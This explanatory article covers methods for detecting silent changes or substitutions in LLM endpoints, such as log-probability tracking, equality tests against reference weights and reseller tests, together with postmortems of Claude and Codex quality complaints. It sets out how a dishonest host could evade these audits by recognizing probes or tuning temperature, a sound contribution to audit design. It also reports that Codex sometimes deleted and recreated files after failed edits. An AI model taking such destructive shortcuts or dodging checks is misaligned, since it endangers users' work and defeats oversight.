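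If a language model grades the answers, a change in the grader can also cause a false alarm. Li recommends having the grader regularly score a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Since those answers never change, a shift in the grader's scores for them must come from the grader. This method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader.

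### Confirming an alarm

A customer should first test the monitor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. It adapts an earlier method that also used positive controls, which are known changes the test should detect. An API customer can create a positive control by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

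After an alarm, the best second method is usually a paired test on saved requests from the customer's own application, since this also shows whether the change affects their work. It helps to score several behaviors separately, because an overall score could hide a change in one of them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that, under a pinned Claude name, one part of the model's bias halved while another did not change. When the researchers tried to recover the June results by requesting maximum effort, the model used its thinking step on every run, compared with 59% of runs in June.

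Even a large difference is hard to interpret without a second method. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the pinned model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but nobody confirmed one, and a bug in the experiment's software could also produce zero every time. Saved log probabilities from May would have helped settle the question. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same pinned name from June to December 2025 and found no change.

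### What the probes can miss

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, because a new chip, a new system prompt or retrained weights can shift the same log probabilities. Some detected changes won't matter to customers. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

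Conversely, a change can matter a great deal without affecting the probes. The letter "x" won't trigger a classifier for cybersecurity, so a monitor that sends it would not have detected OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests or Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. It would also miss faults that appear only with long prompts, and changes in answer length that don't affect the first token. With sticky routing, it may keep testing one group of servers while other customers use another. Customers who depend on long documents or sensitive topics need some probes that include them.

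Hidden reasoning is a growing obstacle. B3IT could not monitor two gpt-oss endpoints on Amazon Bedrock because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers set the temperature, so B3IT's usual approach won't work there either. Fingerprints can use the first token of the visible answer instead, but the model may have to finish reasoning before producing it, which would make 800 requests much more expensive.

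A dishonest provider could also recognize the probes and keep sending them to the old model, or replay its stored responses. Thousands of identical requests for "x" are easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such cheating would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would. Customers can make this cheating harder by using private prompts that resemble their ordinary requests and sending them from the same account.

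## Checking a host against the published weights

Comparing an endpoint with its own past can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If the weights are public, an auditor can look for such faults with a reference copy, which is the published model running on the auditor's own hardware with known settings. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and the copy, then tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

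### Choosing the reference

Which hosts fail depends partly on the settings the auditor chooses for the copy. The auditing system in *IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes that honest hosts use bf16 and counts FP8 as an attack. By that rule, serving DeepSeek-V3 as DeepSeek released it would be an attack, because its published weights are in FP8. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) is more lenient and flags a host only if it differs from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the model.

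The serving engine can affect a model's output as much as the precision does. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how far the tokens from various setups diverged from those of a reference copy running in vLLM. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the average score was 0.02 with an FP8 cache and 0.05 with 4-bit weights. It was 0.06 with unquantized weights in Hugging Face's software, so an honest host using that software would have looked worse than one that had quantized the model to 4 bits.

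Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline, but they point out that users can decide whether to accept such a difference. To set the limit, they suggest that the auditor make one small, known change to the reference copy, such as switching to an FP8 cache, and accept any host that differs from the original copy no more than the changed one does.

### Model Equality Testing

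The method of Gao and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. In its basic form, it uses 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model has to continue for up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. To compare two answers, the Hamming kernel k counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

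$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where x and x′ are reference answers and y and y′ are the host's answers to the same prompt.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two host answers agree at 16, and a reference answer and a host answer agree at 11. The MMD is 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. If the host served the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the MMD would be close to zero. This is the same calculation as the energy distance used for behavioral fingerprints, where the distance between two answers is now the number of positions at which they differ. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

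With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It does less well on commercial services, which often return text without token boundaries, so the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version always detected 4-bit weights but detected 8-bit weights only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

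In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models, and found that 11 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Every endpoint from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that no audited provider saw the results before publication. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost at most $1.

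The count of 11 is for hosts and models from more than two years ago. It also can't be used to work out how many hosts had quantized their models, because a different sampler or prompt template could also cause a failure.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a dishonest host could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by sending the host 100 ordinary user prompts once each. They instead run each prompt 100 times on the reference copy.

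The auditor uses the reference copy's logits to score each answer. A token's rank is 1 if it was the copy's most likely token, 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. If the host's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference answers to that prompt, its r is 0.30.

If the host serves the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the host's model more often picks tokens that rank low in the reference copy, the values bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures any such unevenness:

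$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n},$$

where r₁ to rₙ are the values for the n prompts, sorted from smallest to largest. With 100 prompts, the ideal values are 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995.

Zhu and colleagues tested hosts that send only some requests to a quantized model. The table shows the power of each method, averaged over cases where those requests' share of the total ranges from 0% to 100%. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 5%.

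| Quantized model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Neither method is good at detecting 8-bit weights. The rank-based test did far better at detecting when a host had secretly added a system prompt that encouraged harmful answers, with average power between 85.8% and 89.5%.

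On real services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96% of trials. Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 18.8%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing's alarm rate fell to 21.1%. An auditor who sees a high alarm rate should therefore read some of the answers before accusing the host.

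### Token-DiFR and shared seeds

Much of the difficulty in comparing answers comes from random sampling. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, removes this source of variation by having the host and the auditor use the same random seed. Many engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed and the sampling code can reproduce those numbers and work out which token the host should have chosen.

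The score for each token is the gap between the highest total and the total of the host's token t,

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t),$$

where z is a logit, T is the temperature and g is the random number. In the toy example, the logits of " Paris", " a" and " the" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. If T = 1 and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.2 and 0.3, so the host should return " a". If it returns " Paris" instead, δ is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returns " the", δ is 1.9, and rounding is an unlikely cause.

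The auditor runs the prompt and the host's finished answer through the reference copy together in one prefill pass, without generating any text. Prefill typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. The auditor then caps extreme gaps and averages the scores.

More than 98% of tokens matched when the host followed the agreed settings, but even a quantized model often produces the same token as the original, so detection takes many tokens. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

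| Tokens | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the baseline included honest setups on different GPUs, whose outputs differed more for this model than for the other two. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

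A simpler method, cross-entropy, did detect the change in temperature. It averages how unlikely the host's tokens are according to the reference copy and doesn't need a seed. However, a host that has quantized its model can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. In the experiments, cross-entropy then performed about as well as guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The main practical obstacle is the seed, because the host has to accept one from the customer and use sampling code that the auditor can reproduce. Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so an auditor can run the test today without the host's help. But a dishonest host could serve the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures. Karvonen and colleagues did not test hosts that use speculative decoding. Checking those would require the host to record whether each token was an accepted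 proposal, a replacement or an extra token at the end.

In November 2025 they tried the temperature-0 version on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq came close to the bf16 reference, and SiliconFlow matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra did so at least partly because they used an older prompt template with an older system prompt. An auditor looking only at the scores could have mistaken this for heavy quantization.

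The results for this model had reversed since the summer of 2024, when Groq's endpoint failed one of three tests and DeepInfra's passed all three. The tests differ too much to show that Groq improved or DeepInfra got worse, but a host's old result is a poor guide to its current one.

### Slight and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested which methods fail when a host tries to save money without being caught. Most methods that use only text failed against 8-bit quantization:

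- Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version told FP8 and INT8 models from the originals with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same approach reaches about 98% on completely different models.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU in its original form and 77.8% in FP8.
- Models asked about their size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time.
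- Exact comparison at temperature 0 failed even for honest hosts. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy.

Classifier results may depend on the prompts and the quantization method. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple classifier, based on short sequences of characters, to the answers that Gao and colleagues had published. The classifier separated 8-bit Llama 3 70B from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.45 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is no better than guessing. It also picked the correct host out of nine for only 13% of answers, against 11% by chance.

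A host can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from an INT8 version, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Power falls because sending only a share s of requests to the other model multiplies the difference between the two distributions by s, and the MMD, which is a squared distance, by s². At 20%, only 4% of the original signal is left, so the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many samples to recover the lost power.

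Log probabilities were the strongest evidence available from software, as they are for tracking an endpoint over time. However, hosts often withhold them: Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no log probabilities and two returned only one per token.

### A cheap test for resellers

Resellers may replace a model entirely, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in their audit of shadow APIs. Such a replacement is much easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask for a random choice from a short list, such as a letter, number or color. Models pick some answers more often than others, and these preferred answers differ from model to model. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint.

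A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each of the five questions, and the auditor combines them as follows:

$$T_C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T_C}{\pi}.$$

This lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the first four add nothing to the sum and the combined p-value is 0.0005. An ordinary average of the five p-values would be about 0.4.

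Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another, including models from the same family. They report detailed success rates for four claimed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each. One audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the trusted answers, which the auditor can reuse, took 5,000 requests and cost at most $0.96.

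In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests a reseller was diverting. When half of the requests went to another model, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and by less than two with 500. The simulated reseller diverted requests at random, so these figures don't apply to a reseller that recognizes the questions and answers them with the right model.

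The test's main weakness is that it can fail resellers that serve the correct model. DeepSeek Flash almost always failed when the reseller had added a system prompt about style or format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A failed test therefore shows that the reseller's service behaves differently from the developer's, which may well matter to a customer, but it doesn't prove that the reseller has swapped the model. The experiments did not include quantized versions.

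### Tool calls at Kimi hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of the company's Kimi K2 models. It measures how often the host's tool calls have the required format, and how closely the requests that trigger a tool call match those that trigger one on Moonshot's own API.

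The table shows the share of tool calls with the correct format on November 15, 2025, for selected hosts and for two open-source engines:

| Host or engine | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together AI | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
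| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |

A host could do well with one model and badly with another on the same day. The lowest scores are close to those of the open-source engines, so these hosts may simply have been running standard software with the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the published Kimi K2 on vLLM and got results so poor that he or she called them "broken".

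Moonshot AI recommends guided encoding, in which the engine allows only tokens that fit the required format. This can fix the format of a tool call but not the decision whether to make one. All of Groq's calls for K2 0905 had the correct format, but its agreement score was 69.5%, below Moonshot's minimum of 80%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made 644 calls, while Moonshot's API made 1,274. Moonshot's own API averaged 84% in repeated tests, so a host can't reasonably be expected to reach 100%.

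It is unclear whether hosts have improved since then. Both sets of scores come from a single day. Karvonen and colleagues quote figures of 61% to 72% for some hosts from an earlier version, but those come from a coarser measure.

Moonshot AI has since replaced the verifier with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many reports of poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, so the company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode on its own API. The company also found "widespread" differences between other hosts and its own service. The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks, including long mathematics problems meant to expose cache faults and quantization losses that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with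 eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release. It has promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement gives scores only for its own API.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor needs | Size of one test | Smallest change detected reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the host and a reference copy | About 250 requests, under $1 | 4-bit weights; 8-bit weights in some large models |
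| Rank-based Uniformity Test | Text from the host; a reference copy with logits | 100 requests and 10,000 reference answers | 4-bit weights in some models |
| Token-DiFR | A reference copy with logits; a shared seed, or temperature 0 | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000 to 5,000 for an FP8 cache | FP8 KV cache |
| Reseller test | Text from the reseller and a trusted endpoint | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048 | A different model, even from the same family |
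| K2 Vendor Verifier | Tool calls from the host and Moonshot's API | 4,000 requests | Faulty tool calls; not designed to identify quantization |

Token-DiFR is the best choice when the host cooperates, because it detects the smallest changes and needs little text. If the host might cheat, the rank-based test has the advantage that its prompts look like ordinary traffic, though it will probably miss 8-bit weights.

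An outsider can't run a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, which rules out the first three methods. The reseller test still works if the trusted endpoint is the developer's own API or another service the auditor already trusts. The test can show that a reseller differs from the developer, but not that the developer serves the model it originally tested. If the developer quantized the model everywhere before the auditor collected any answers, the reseller and the developer would still match. The developer has the weights, so it could use Token-DiFR to look for faults on its own servers. Outsiders have to compare the endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior, using methods such as log probability tracking or B3IT, or ask the developer for proof, such as hardware attestation.

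## Tracing user complaints to a cause

Most investigations of a served model begin when users complain that it got worse. In 2025 and 2026, three waves of such complaints led Anthropic and OpenAI to look for causes. The companies found many small faults, some serious for the people affected, but no secret switch to a quantized model.

### Weighing a complaint

People can get worse results from a model that hasn't changed. Once the novelty fades, they notice mistakes they used to overlook, and they give the model harder work. The Hacker News commenter turnsout notes that the "same task" is no longer the same after another month of development on the codebase. A user may also have dropped a helpful detail from a prompt without realizing it mattered.

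Users can also complain sincerely because of bad luck. Suppose a model fails at 10% of tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. The average user sees two failures, but about 4.3% of users see five or more. Among 10,000 users, about 430 people each week would see the model fail at least two and a half times as often as usual, even though it hasn't changed.

A low, steady rate of complaints is therefore weak evidence. A sudden rise is stronger evidence, and so are many reports of the same odd symptom, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, which a user's mood can't explain.

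Sometimes the model or the app has changed, but users and the company disagree about whether the change is an improvement. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, the model gave less detail, used less formatting, and answered simple questions directly with just enough context. Some users will find such answers clearer, while others may think the model has become lazy.

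### GPT-4 in 2023

In July 2023, after weeks of complaints about GPT-4, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made it dumber. He suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice problems they had missed. A few days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which seemed to prove the users right. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

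The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score and one that always answers "not prime" gets zero, though neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The programming result also had a harmless explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks as part of the program.

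Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers to their test. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. Always answering "prime" would have scored only 50%, well below the March version, so some of the loss was real. The researchers attributed part of it to the June version's weaker response to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A developer who relied on such a prompt got worse answers, though rewording the prompt might have fixed them.

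OpenAI's API offered the two versions under separate dated names, so the study didn't uncover an unannounced change. But it showed that a change in a model's habits or formatting can look like a sharp loss of ability.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and complaints followed within days. According to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技, users in China complained most about a loss of intelligence, and many believed that OpenAI was routing them to weaker models. Users elsewhere had more trouble connecting. The report attributes the problems to a shortage of computing power but offers no evidence.

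It also says that OpenAI had begun to address the problem, without quoting the company. On September 15, OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app, and some users said it helped but didn't solve the problem. If they were right, at least part of the fault may have been in the app. But people often expect an improvement when they have just installed an update, so their impressions are weak evidence too.

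快科技 recommends a web page meant to detect a substituted model. The page gives Astra three tasks that involve random choices and compares the answers with known response patterns of GPT models. Miao and colleagues used the same principle to test resellers, with 250 requests per audit, and measured the error rates. 快科技 gives no error rate for the web page, so a bad result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the model was switched.

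Another possible source of disappointment is that users who switched from the older GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra may have found it worse for some professional tasks from the first day. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found at launch that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on several benchmarks but scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

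Two other things were changing at the same time. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had revised several benchmark figures after publishing its announcement, so users comparing their own results with the official ones needed to know which revision they had read. OpenAI was also testing a new way for Codex to handle long sessions, and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. None of this rules out rerouting, which OpenAI had used with Codex in February. To test for it, someone would need to resend requests saved from the first days and compare the new responses, including the model names in them, with the original ones.

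### Anthropic, September 2025

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic at first had difficulty telling these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation late that month, when they became more frequent and persistent. The engineers found three faults that overlapped in time:

| Fault | Started | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
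| Routing to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty top-k, Claude Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Faulty top-k, Claude Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |

The September 4 routing fix took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's Vertex AI, and it had still not fully reached Amazon's Bedrock when Anthropic published its postmortem.

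A routing fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. The load-balancing change of August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31.

Anthropic does not give the loss of quality on those servers. If accuracy there was 20 percentage points lower, the average over all requests fell by

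$$0.008 \times 20 = 0.16\ \text{points}, \qquad 0.16 \times 20 = 3.2\ \text{points}.$$

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, an unpaired benchmark would need about 980,000 questions per run to reliably detect the smaller drop, and about 2,600 to detect the larger one. No company runs a million-question test after each router change. During most of August, an average score would have looked normal however carefully Anthropic calculated it.

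About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If the router had assigned each message independently, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after 45 messages, even at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%. But the routing was sticky, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, which explains why their reports contradicted each other.

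**Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked questions in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's first public notice, which Willison quotes, described 56.5 hours of lower quality for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 25 to 28, and attributed it to a rollout of the inference stack. Those dates match this fault, which lasted until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

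The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test takes few resources to run and looks for a fault that a benchmark could easily miss, because a model can produce one stray word and still reach the right answer.

The **top-k fault** began with a precision mismatch that Anthropic first noticed in December 2024. At temperature 0, its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works in FP32. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) left some operations in FP32, so steps that should have picked the same most likely token were comparing numbers rounded differently.

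The earlier " Paris" example can illustrate how this makes a token disappear, though Anthropic's real code is more complicated:

1. In FP32, " Paris" has a probability of 0.66524.
2. Near that value, bf16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart, so the bf16 copy becomes 0.66406.
3. One step finds the highest probability in FP32 and sets 0.66524 as the minimum for the next step.
4. The next step reads the bf16 copy, finds that 0.66406 is below the minimum, and discards " Paris".

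In December, the engineers added a workaround for temperature 0. In August 2025 they traced the mismatch to a compiler setting and rewrote the sampling code to remove it. They then removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug in the approximate top-k routine, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens.

That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers isolated the bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) and wrong ones on TPUs, which showed that the fault lay below their sampling code. They confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic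 rolled back the change there too. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change on that model as a precaution.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups of servers before wider release. It says these missed the faults partly because the tests were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answers still looked right. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them to a load-balancing change that seemed routine. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on the production servers, where a routing fault can show up.

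### OpenAI Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex grew around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. OpenAI's own use of the product and its main metrics showed no clear problem, but in late October the company assigned engineers to investigate full time. A week later, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the engineers had found several small problems and no single large one.

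The team first switched all employees to the setup that outside users had, so that they would see what customers saw. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for some users. Every flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so removing them left far fewer explanations to consider. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

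**Older hardware.** The engineers trained models that used details of users' requests, such as the app version, time of day, server cluster and type of chip, to predict whether those users would keep using Codex. They also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. The evaluations are better evidence than the predictions, because users on different machines may differ in other ways that affect whether they stay.

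**Repeated compaction.** When a conversation nearly fills the model's input limit, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse with each of these compactions in a session. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail would have a 59% chance of surviving five summaries.

The share of Codex sessions that used compaction grew, which can lower average quality even if the software doesn't change. Suppose Codex completes 80% of tasks without compaction and 60% with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the average completion rate falls from 78% to 74%. OpenAI changed the process to avoid summarizing summaries, and added a warning that recommends shorter conversations.

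The problem has not gone away completely. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that each compaction could lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. OpenAI's experimental alternative to compaction lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the earlier windows remain searchable.

**Constrained sampling.** A bug in the code that holds Codex's output to a required format produced sequences unlike any the model had learned to continue, and the model could then switch languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all of those sessions had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points, so users' descriptions of the symptom were far more useful than an average score.

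The engineers also found that when an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted and recreated the file, which was dangerous if something interrupted the process. In other sessions, it kept retrying slow tasks with longer and longer time limits.

Much of the report describes explanations the team rejected. The engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API that Codex uses, and compared the raw tokens that different versions sent to the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools and concluded these did not affect performance. They also tested recent Codex versions, two months of prompt changes and the web search option, and found no cause of a decline.

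Tibo doesn't give start dates for the faults, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long they lasted. The report came 46 days after the launch of GPT-5-Codex. By then, some fixes were already in place, and the one for constrained sampling was due within days. The report doesn't directly explain why internal tests had missed the problems, but its remedies suggest that employees had not been using the same setup as customers, and that each fault affected too few sessions or too little of the hardware to move the main metrics.

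### Anthropic, April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 also had three causes, but this time all were in the software around the model. Anthropic quickly established that its API and inference systems were unaffected. The problems affected people using Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) or the Cowork app, but not developers who called the API from their own programs.

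The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic cut Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Code had sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. It made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, 34 days after the cut.

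The reasoning bug lasted 15 days, from March 26 to April 10. Claude normally has access to its earlier reasoning, including why it made each edit. When a session resumed after an hour of inactivity, the server had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning at that point to reduce the processing needed. Because of the bug, the server then removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn in that session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the server removed even the reasoning behind that step. Claude continued to work, but without its earlier reasoning it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

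The same bug kept changing the beginning of each request, so the server could not reuse its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Complaints about forgetfulness and about usage limits, which seemed unrelated, could therefore help identify a single cause.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two other experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing versions built for the public. After finding the cause, they gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

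InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected Anthropic of using speed as an excuse to save money on idle sessions. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that resuming a 900,000-token session could use up much of a customer's allowance. Both motives are plausible, but the diagnosis is the same either way, because nobody intended to remove the reasoning on every turn.

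Anthropic made the last change on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7. It added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, a procedure called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

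The 3% drop comes from one evaluation among several, and Anthropic gives no error bar. Someone who tests many lines on many benchmarks will find a few drops by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one line had little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

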